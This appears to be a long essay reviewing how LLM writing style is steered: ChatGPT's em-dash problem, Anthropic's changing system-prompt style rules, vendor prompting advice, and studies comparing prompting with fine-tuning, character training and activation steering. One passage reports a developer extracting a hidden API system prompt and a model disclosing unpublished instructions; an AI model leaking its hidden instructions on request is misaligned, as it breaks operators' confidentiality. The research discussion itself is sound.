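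Another user selected sentences containing an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace it, but the new version still had one. Someone else proposed a long persona prompt about a student whose professor gives a zero to any work with an em dash. This user called the prompt ridiculous and said it sometimes worked, but nobody in the thread counted how often.

In November 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which are saved preferences that ChatGPT applies to later conversations. He wrote that "it finally does what it's supposed to do", conceding that the complaints had been justified. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*, people replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using dashes despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash.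 The apology contained an em dash, but there is no sign that anyone had told ChatGPT not to use one there.

The complaints and the exceptions can't show how often ChatGPT failed, because people post failures and have little reason to post an ordinary answer without dashes. If a million users with the instruction each received one answer a day, and the model broke the rule in one answer out of a thousand, there would be 1,000 failures a day, more than enough to fill the replies to Altman's post. An instruction that worked only half the time could produce the same replies.

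The instruction Altman described began to work at about the time OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Gizmodo suggests that OpenAI may have found a way to give custom instructions more weight. The company could have done that by training the model, changing how ChatGPT presents the instructions to it, or both, and it isn't clear from the announcement which.

Training probably accounts for much of the improvement. In Freeburg's tests, which didn't use ChatGPT's custom instructions, newer models still obeyed the ban on em dashes better than GPT-4.1 did. If training was the main cause, much the same instruction worked better after November 2025 because the model had changed. The earlier failures showed that prompts couldn't control em dashes in one model, but that conclusion didn't hold for its successors.

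### Style rules that come and go

Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see which style rules the company adds and drops. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which often exist because somebody once did something stupid. By that reading, a rule against a word suggests that the model overused it.

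Anthropic has a rule that Claude should avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The table shows the rule's history, based on Anthropic's published prompts and Willison's comparisons of successive versions.

| Model | Date | Rule against the three words |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | No |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes, with a reason |
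| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes, with a reason |
| Opus 4.7, updated prompt | November 2026 | No |

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison presumes that Anthropic dropped the rule because the new model no longer had the habit. If he is right, training removed the habit from Opus 4.7, but it returned in a later model. Anthropic may instead have dropped the rule to shorten the prompt, then restored it after complaints. When it dropped the rule, Anthropic also dropped one against writing actions between asterisks.

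The newer wording adds that such words "come off as disingenuous". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the rule a "hot fix" and suggests that either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or somebody reported it too late. The second explanation is less likely, because Anthropic's earlier prompts already included a rule against the same three words by February.

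Anthropic also added style rules to a model it had already released. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian version of the model's prompt page, has entries for 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The July prompt has no rule about dashes. The October prompt has a rule telling Claude to write plainly and avoid several "mannered devices", including asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y", colons that set up a reveal, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". The November prompt keeps this rule.

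More than three months after Opus 5's prompt appeared, Anthropic evidently thought these habits needed correcting and a prompt was a reasonable way to correct them. It hasn't published counts of the habits from before and after. The prompt also contains the devices it prohibits. One sentence, about how Claude should discuss export controls, has an aside between em dashes, and another says that a request to argue for a position is a request for its defenders' case, "not for Claude's own view". The Fable 5.1 prompt (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026) bans "genuinely" and later tells Claude to acknowledge people's bad experiences "genuinely". It is unknown whether these examples weaken the rules.

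System prompts from the same date can give different models quite different style rules. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the November prompt restricts emoji and bars bullets in reports and explanations unless the user asks for a list. The Opus 5 prompt of the same date has no emoji rule and allows bullets wherever they help with clarity. If Anthropic chose the rules to suit each model's habits, no single list of directives would improve every model.

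### Did a ban on bullets change the prose?

A rule against bullets could remove the bullets but leave the habit of writing in short, separate points. Breunig thinks this happened with Fable 5 and Opus 5. He describes them as writing bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs, and attributes this partly to a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule. It rules out formatting in friendly or emotional chats and gives the reason, which is that formatting can make them feel too formal.

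Breunig's own examples weaken this explanation, though substitution of this kind is plausible. According to Breunig, Opus 5 has the same fault, although its published prompt from July permitted bullets. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes similar writing, warning developers that the model can write dense shorthand with chains of arrows in long tasks with many tool calls. Developers reach the model through the API, where updates to the chat app's prompt don't apply. Long tasks differ from chats, so the shorthand may have another cause, but the compressed style seems to come at least partly from training.

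Breunig gives no counts or sample answers. A direct test would be to send Fable 5 the same questions through the API with the old prompt, with that prompt minus the rule about bullets, and with no system prompt. If readers found the prose equally choppy in all three cases, the rule couldn't be the cause.

### Prompts that nobody publishes

Anthropic publishes only some of the instructions its chat models receive. Its *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. Its reply included detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to additional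 blocks of instructions.

Claude's instructions can also change during a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt mentions a reminder that Anthropic may attach to a user's message to help the model keep following its instructions in long conversations. This suggests that Anthropic considers drift a real problem. If Claude keeps to a style throughout a long conversation, the user can't tell how much of that consistency comes from the original instruction and how much from reminders.

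Developers who use an API may not start with a blank context either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, got the right answer, and concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt (*55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*). Another developer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the prompt's text, which set the length of answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. An experiment that compares a style directive with "no system prompt" may therefore be comparing it with a prompt the researcher can't see.

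All this makes it hard to infer a prompt's effect from changes over time. Suppose users notice that Claude uses fewer dashes in November than in August. The cause might be the published rule against dashes, an unpublished rule, a change to the model, or a change in what people ask. A company could separate these causes by giving the new prompt to a random half of its users and counting dashes in both groups, but no such test appears on any of the prompt pages.

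### What the companies advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of banning markdown. Anthropic's guide for Claude 4 gave the same advice in the same words. This makes sense because a prohibition leaves the model's defaults to determine the replacement, while a positive instruction specifies it.

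Neither guide gives figures comparing the two kinds of instruction. Anthropic doesn't follow the advice strictly. Its longer sample prompt for reducing formatting asks for clear prose but also contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and a sentence beginning with "NEVER". The prompts for the Claude apps and Codex also contain many prohibitions. Explicit bans have also worked well in experiments, including Freeburg's on em dashes. A ban may be better when the unwanted feature is easy to name, while a positive description may be better when the user wants a different kind of prose.

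The guide also recommends giving reasons for instructions. It describes "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A reason can cover cases the rule leaves out, such as arrows or emoji, which the same program might also have trouble with. Anthropic also suggests writing the prompt in the style the user wants back, and calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control tone.

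Instructions written for one model can be wrong for the next. Anthropic says its own sample prompt against excessive formatting can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs, because that model already formats less. The guide to Fable 5 also warns that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. Breunig mentions a reviewer, Mike Taylor, who got terrible slides from Fable with his existing instructions, and much better slides after he deleted a good part of those instructions. Prompt writers may have worded some instructions too strongly because older models half ignored them, and a model that follows instructions more closely then overdoes it.

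For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that a short request for brevity works as well as naming each unwanted pattern. However, the sample request is around 90 words long and names several patterns, including sentence fragments, abbreviations and chains of arrows. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic describes removing more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced several rules about comments with a single instruction to match the surrounding code. This is good evidence that those models didn't need the old rules to write working code. But coding evaluations might not detect a change in prose style, and Anthropic later made the style rules in Opus 5's chat prompt longer.

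In its guidance for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers of conversational products that they may need to specify personality, warmth and formatting. A separate setting controls length. It defaults to medium, and OpenAI suggests starting with low for concise answers. Chat app users have simpler controls, such as ChatGPT's personalities and custom instructions or Claude's preferences and writing styles.

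A built-in personality may have an advantage over one that a user writes. OpenAI wrote a prompt for its Nerdy personality and also rewarded the model during training for answering in that style, so the prompt triggered a style the model had already learned. Another company's model, given the same prompt, would answer in whatever style it happened to associate with those words.

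## Comparisons with changing the model itself

If a model still can't write in a style after retraining, the problem isn't specific to prompts. Retraining has succeeded at some tasks where prompting failed. Readers preferred imitations by models trained on an author's complete works to imitations by skilled human writers, and a small model trained on chat users' messages wrote much more like a user than a prompted GPT-4o did. But in another case retraining removed some of the machine's style without adding the target's, and in one comparison a system prompt produced the requested style more reliably than retraining did.

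### Training on an author's complete works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning. The study used 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three writers from leading US creative writing programmes each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice by literature PhD students, and a detailed outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

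For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write each passage from its description. They left out the passages that the imitations would be compared with.

Readers then chose between a human imitation and an AI one without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. When judging style, readers also saw the author's original passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI imitation.

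| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper's main figures are odds ratios, which make these preferences look larger than they are. When trained writers judged the style of fine-tuned imitations, the odds ratio was 8.16, but they chose the AI imitation less than three times as often as the human one. The paper divides the odds of choosing the AI imitation (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human one (about 0.35), which squares the preference. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this squaring. For style, trained writers preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones by about 2.5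 to 1, rather than the paper's "six- to eight-fold" margin.

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Since fine-tuning presumably changed only GPT-4o's weights, this is further evidence against Sawant's conclusion in PersonalBench that a model's signature is "architecturally embedded".

The prompts were unusually thorough, so careless prompting doesn't explain the gap, but the difference in the amount of text might. A prompted model had 20 excerpts, while even the smallest fine-tuning run processed nearly 900,000 tokens, judging by its cost. Fine-tuned models with more training text did no better than those with less, but the study can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of supplying far more of the author's writing.

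Readers also never compared a prompted imitation directly with a fine-tuned one, and each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. Any single passage could have been unusually good by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why readers preferred the AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate better from a prompt.

### Training on one scientist's papers

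Most people who want a model to write like them haven't published several books. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) tested a case closer to theirs, with 487 paragraphs from about 36 papers by one scientist. Three small models paraphrased every paragraph. Chakravorty then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. The training used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

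On paragraphs kept out of training, the rewrites sounded less like a machine but not much more like the scientist. Five judge models rated them 22% less AI-like than the paraphrases. But a classifier trained to tell the scientist's paragraphs from the paraphrases gave the rewrites only a 51% to 53% probability of being the scientist's. On nine measures, such as sentence length and comma rate, the rewrites were hardly any closer to the scientist's average than the paraphrases were. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones.

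The task may have been hard partly because scientific prose is conventional and the scientist had co-authors on some of the papers, so the models may not have been learning one person's voice. Chakravorty also didn't test a prompted model on the same task, and it might have done even worse.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an author's subjects along with the style, so a model trained on a gardening columnist may mention gardens in a letter to the bank. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) warns that such a model may reproduce training passages or ignore the content the user asked for. Chakrabarty and colleagues included a description of the content in every training example, which should reduce the problem, and they found no passages copied word for word.

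### Replies on social media

Fine-tuning had mixed effects when researchers added it to an already detailed prompt. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate particular users by writing one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They first gave the models a description of the user, then added ten of the user's earlier replies, then related posts by the same user, and finally fine-tuning. For each setup, they trained a new classifier to tell the model's replies from real ones. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier did no better than chance.

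With only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, almost the same as without it. Adding sample replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, and the one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, was no harder to detect than the small ones.

Fine-tuning tended to make models already tuned as assistants harder to detect, but it made several base models easier to detect. This is probably because fine-tuning removed an assistant's voice that the base models never had. In their discussion, Pagan and colleagues describe the effects of fine-tuning as "negligible or even adverse", which is too pessimistic for the assistant models.

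The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning beats prompting, because the researchers tested fine-tuning only in combination with the full prompt. They also seem to have trained each model on all the users' replies together, which would teach it how people on a platform write in general rather than how a particular user writes.

The setups that were hardest to detect as machine-written produced replies less similar in content to what the user had actually written. On Reddit, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accuracy of meaning are competing goals.

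But a lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean a worse reply. Suppose half the replies to a politician's post are praise and half are insults. A bland comment about the policy will be somewhat similar to all of them, while a vivid insult will closely match only the other insults. The insult could easily have a lower average similarity, even though it's more like something a person would write.

Another test suggests that the two goals are nearly unrelated. Each model wrote 20 replies to each post. The researchers picked the reply closest in content to the real one and, separately, the reply scored as most human by a second classifier. The two methods picked the same reply about 5% to 10% of the time. They would agree 5% of the time by chance, and less often if the goals competed. On Reddit, picking the most human-looking reply also left the median similarity almost unchanged, at 0.19.

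### Models trained to write as users

Retraining had its clearest advantage in writing the user's side of a conversation with a chatbot. Real users type imprecise messages and reveal what they want over several turns. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained two base Llama models on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's. For comparison, they prompted assistants to play a user who is brief, spreads information over several turns and makes the occasional typo. They tried several versions of the prompt and kept the one that did best in a preliminary test.

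The table's middle column gives Pangram's average rating of how likely the opening messages were to be human-written. The last column is for a test in which the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A model failed if it behaved like an assistant and answered.

| Writer | Rated as human | Stayed in the user's role |
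|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned and prompted | 0.2% | 63.3% |
| UserLM-8b, trained on users' messages | 80.2% | 94.0% |
| Real users | 90.2% | Not tested |

Model size can't explain the difference. UserLM-8b and the tuned Llama model come from the same base model, and GPT-4o is more capable than either.

Instruction tuning can make a model's default voice harder to change by retraining as well as by prompting. Naous and colleagues trained models on hundreds of thousands of conversations, and those that started from instruction-tuned models predicted real users' messages less accurately than those that started from base models. Among the models that started out tuned, the one with 8 billion parameters even did worse than the one with 1 billion. The retraining hadn't fully undone the earlier tuning.

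The Pangram ratings may overstate how human the retrained models' writing is because, as Naous and colleagues note, detectors focus on text written in an assistant's voice. The 3% detection rate for the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o may be misleading for the same reason. Pagan and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new classifier for each setup, and these classifiers were still right at least 70% of the time.

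### A new default character

OpenAI rewarded its models for answering in the Nerdy style, but it hasn't published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open method for training a personality into a model. They used it to give three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
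2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with those statements in its system prompt. The small model answers the same questions without them.
3. DPO trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
4. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it further on these.

To measure how well a persona lasted, the researchers added an instruction to each of 500 prompts telling the model to drop it. One of the eight versions of this instruction told the model to answer in a way that "feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each answer expressed. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to a generic assistant's voice. Activation steering held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Character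 training did best on average.

This test favours training by design. If a user asks a sarcastic assistant for its natural voice, a prompted model that drops the sarcasm is following the user's instruction, whereas in the trained model sarcasm has become the natural voice. The result is good evidence that training changed the default, but it doesn't show that the prompted models were bad at following style instructions. A lasting persona is also a drawback for anyone who later wants a different style.

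In another test, the original model answered a question in its default voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's score for recognising the persona, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after the third training step, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after the fourth. Maiya and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the earlier answer, which they say pulled the model back towards the assistant's voice. That fits the idea that models drift out of character by imitating their own replies, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with a first answer in character or include system prompts in it.

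Character training also usually produced more coherent answers. A judge model chose them over prompted answers 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which also wrote the training examples, so it may have been biased towards answers that resembled its own.

GLM 4.5 Air produced those examples from a system prompt, so a prompt was enough to evoke the personas in a larger model. Character training then copied the result into smaller models. The comparison is therefore partly between how a small model and a larger one respond to a prompt.

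Doan and colleagues used a similar method to build training data. Their assistant wrote replies with a description of the user's style in its system prompt, but they left that description out of the stored examples. Models trained on these conversations matched their users' style more closely without being instructed to.

Retraining can have side effects that a removable prompt doesn't. In Maiya and colleagues' results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with one benevolent persona and to 47.4% with another. They nevertheless write that only a deliberately malicious persona notably lowered scores on general benchmarks.

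### Turning a system prompt into an edit

Activation steering edits a model's internal state, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Researchers look for a direction in that state that corresponds to a style, then push the state along it.

To find such a direction, Xu and Sheng gave a model 10,000 ordinary instructions twice, once on their own and once with a system prompt that asked for a style such as pessimism. They recorded the internal state at the final token each time and averaged the differences:

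$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{style}}(x_i) - h_{\text{neutral}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction, $N$ is 10,000, and $h$ is the internal state at a given layer. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each instruction and leaves mainly the effect of the system prompt. Xu and Sheng rescaled $r$ to length 1 to get $\hat r$. They then tried the directions from different layers and used GPT-4 to choose the one that produced the style best.

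Activation steering usually adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs. Xu and Sheng edited the weights once instead. They replaced each matrix $W$ that writes into the internal state with

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

This multiplies the part of the output along $\hat r$ by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer's output is 0.5 along the direction for pessimism and 2 along another direction. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the 0.5 becomes 1.1 and the 2 stays the same. But −0.5 would become −1.1, so by this formula the edit can also push the model further from the style, which adding a fixed amount wouldn't do.

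Xu and Sheng also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 10,000 GPT-4-generated examples per style. The trained versions followed the requested style 82% of the time, compared with 99% for a system prompt and 95% for the edit. A prompt therefore produced obvious styles, such as rap or French, much more reliably than this form of retraining. The trained versions' answers scored 7.7 out of 10 for quality, about the same as the prompted ones (7.6) and higher than the edited ones (7.1).

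The comparison is slightly biased towards the edit, because GPT-4 helped choose the edit's direction and then scored the results. The results are also sensitive to the edit's strength, $\alpha$. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 the style appeared only 45% of the time. Quality also fell to 5.2 at 1.0, which is odd because a weaker edit should keep quality closer to the model's original 7.9.

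In their test of long conversations, Xu and Sheng limited the context to 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text when a conversation outgrew it. The system prompt worked well until about the 36th turn, when it was deleted and the style disappeared with it. Chat software can avoid this problem by keeping the system prompt and deleting old messages instead. The edit kept the style above 98% throughout and took up no context, which is an advantage when the context is short.

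The edit still depends on the prompt it replaces, because its direction is the average effect of that prompt. Like contrastive decoding, the method can only strengthen what the prompt already evokes. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that it can't create styles the model never learned. When they tried to make the model play a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the edited model was inconsistent and showed less of the character's expertise than a prompted one.

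Anand and colleagues got their direction by comparing a tuned model with its base version rather than from a prompt. That direction leads away from the assistant's voice, but not towards any particular person's.

### Corrections from an author's own text

An author's writing can supply details that a prompt doesn't evoke, and a model may be able to use them without retraining. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimate how fine-tuning on an author's writing would change a model's logits, then apply those changes directly.

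The program first compares the model's predictions with what the author really wrote. Suppose one of a scientist's earlier titles begins with "Toward", and the model gave that word a probability of 5%. The correction is +0.95 for "Toward" and, for every other token, minus the probability the model gave it. The program then adjusts the logits for the new text:

$$z' = z + \eta \sum_s M_s\, r_s$$

$r_s$ is the correction at position $s$ in the author's text, and $\eta$ sets the overall strength. $M_s$ estimates how much a correction at that position should affect the token the model is about to write. The program computes $M_s$ by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and recording which logits rise and fall together in the two contexts.

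Zhang and colleagues tested the weightless method on paper titles, news headlines and rewritten tweets. For paper titles, they scored how many words Qwen3 8B's version shared with the author's real title. Prompting with five samples of the author's work scored 0.372, the weightless method 0.440 and fine-tuning 0.461. Averaged over all three tasks, the weightless method slightly outperformed fine-tuning. Its advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from learning from the model's errors on the author's text, which doesn't require new weights.

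These tasks provide little evidence about longer prose, because a title has little room for a personal voice and the score rewards guessing the right topic words as much as matching the author's style. The method also requires access to the model's internals.
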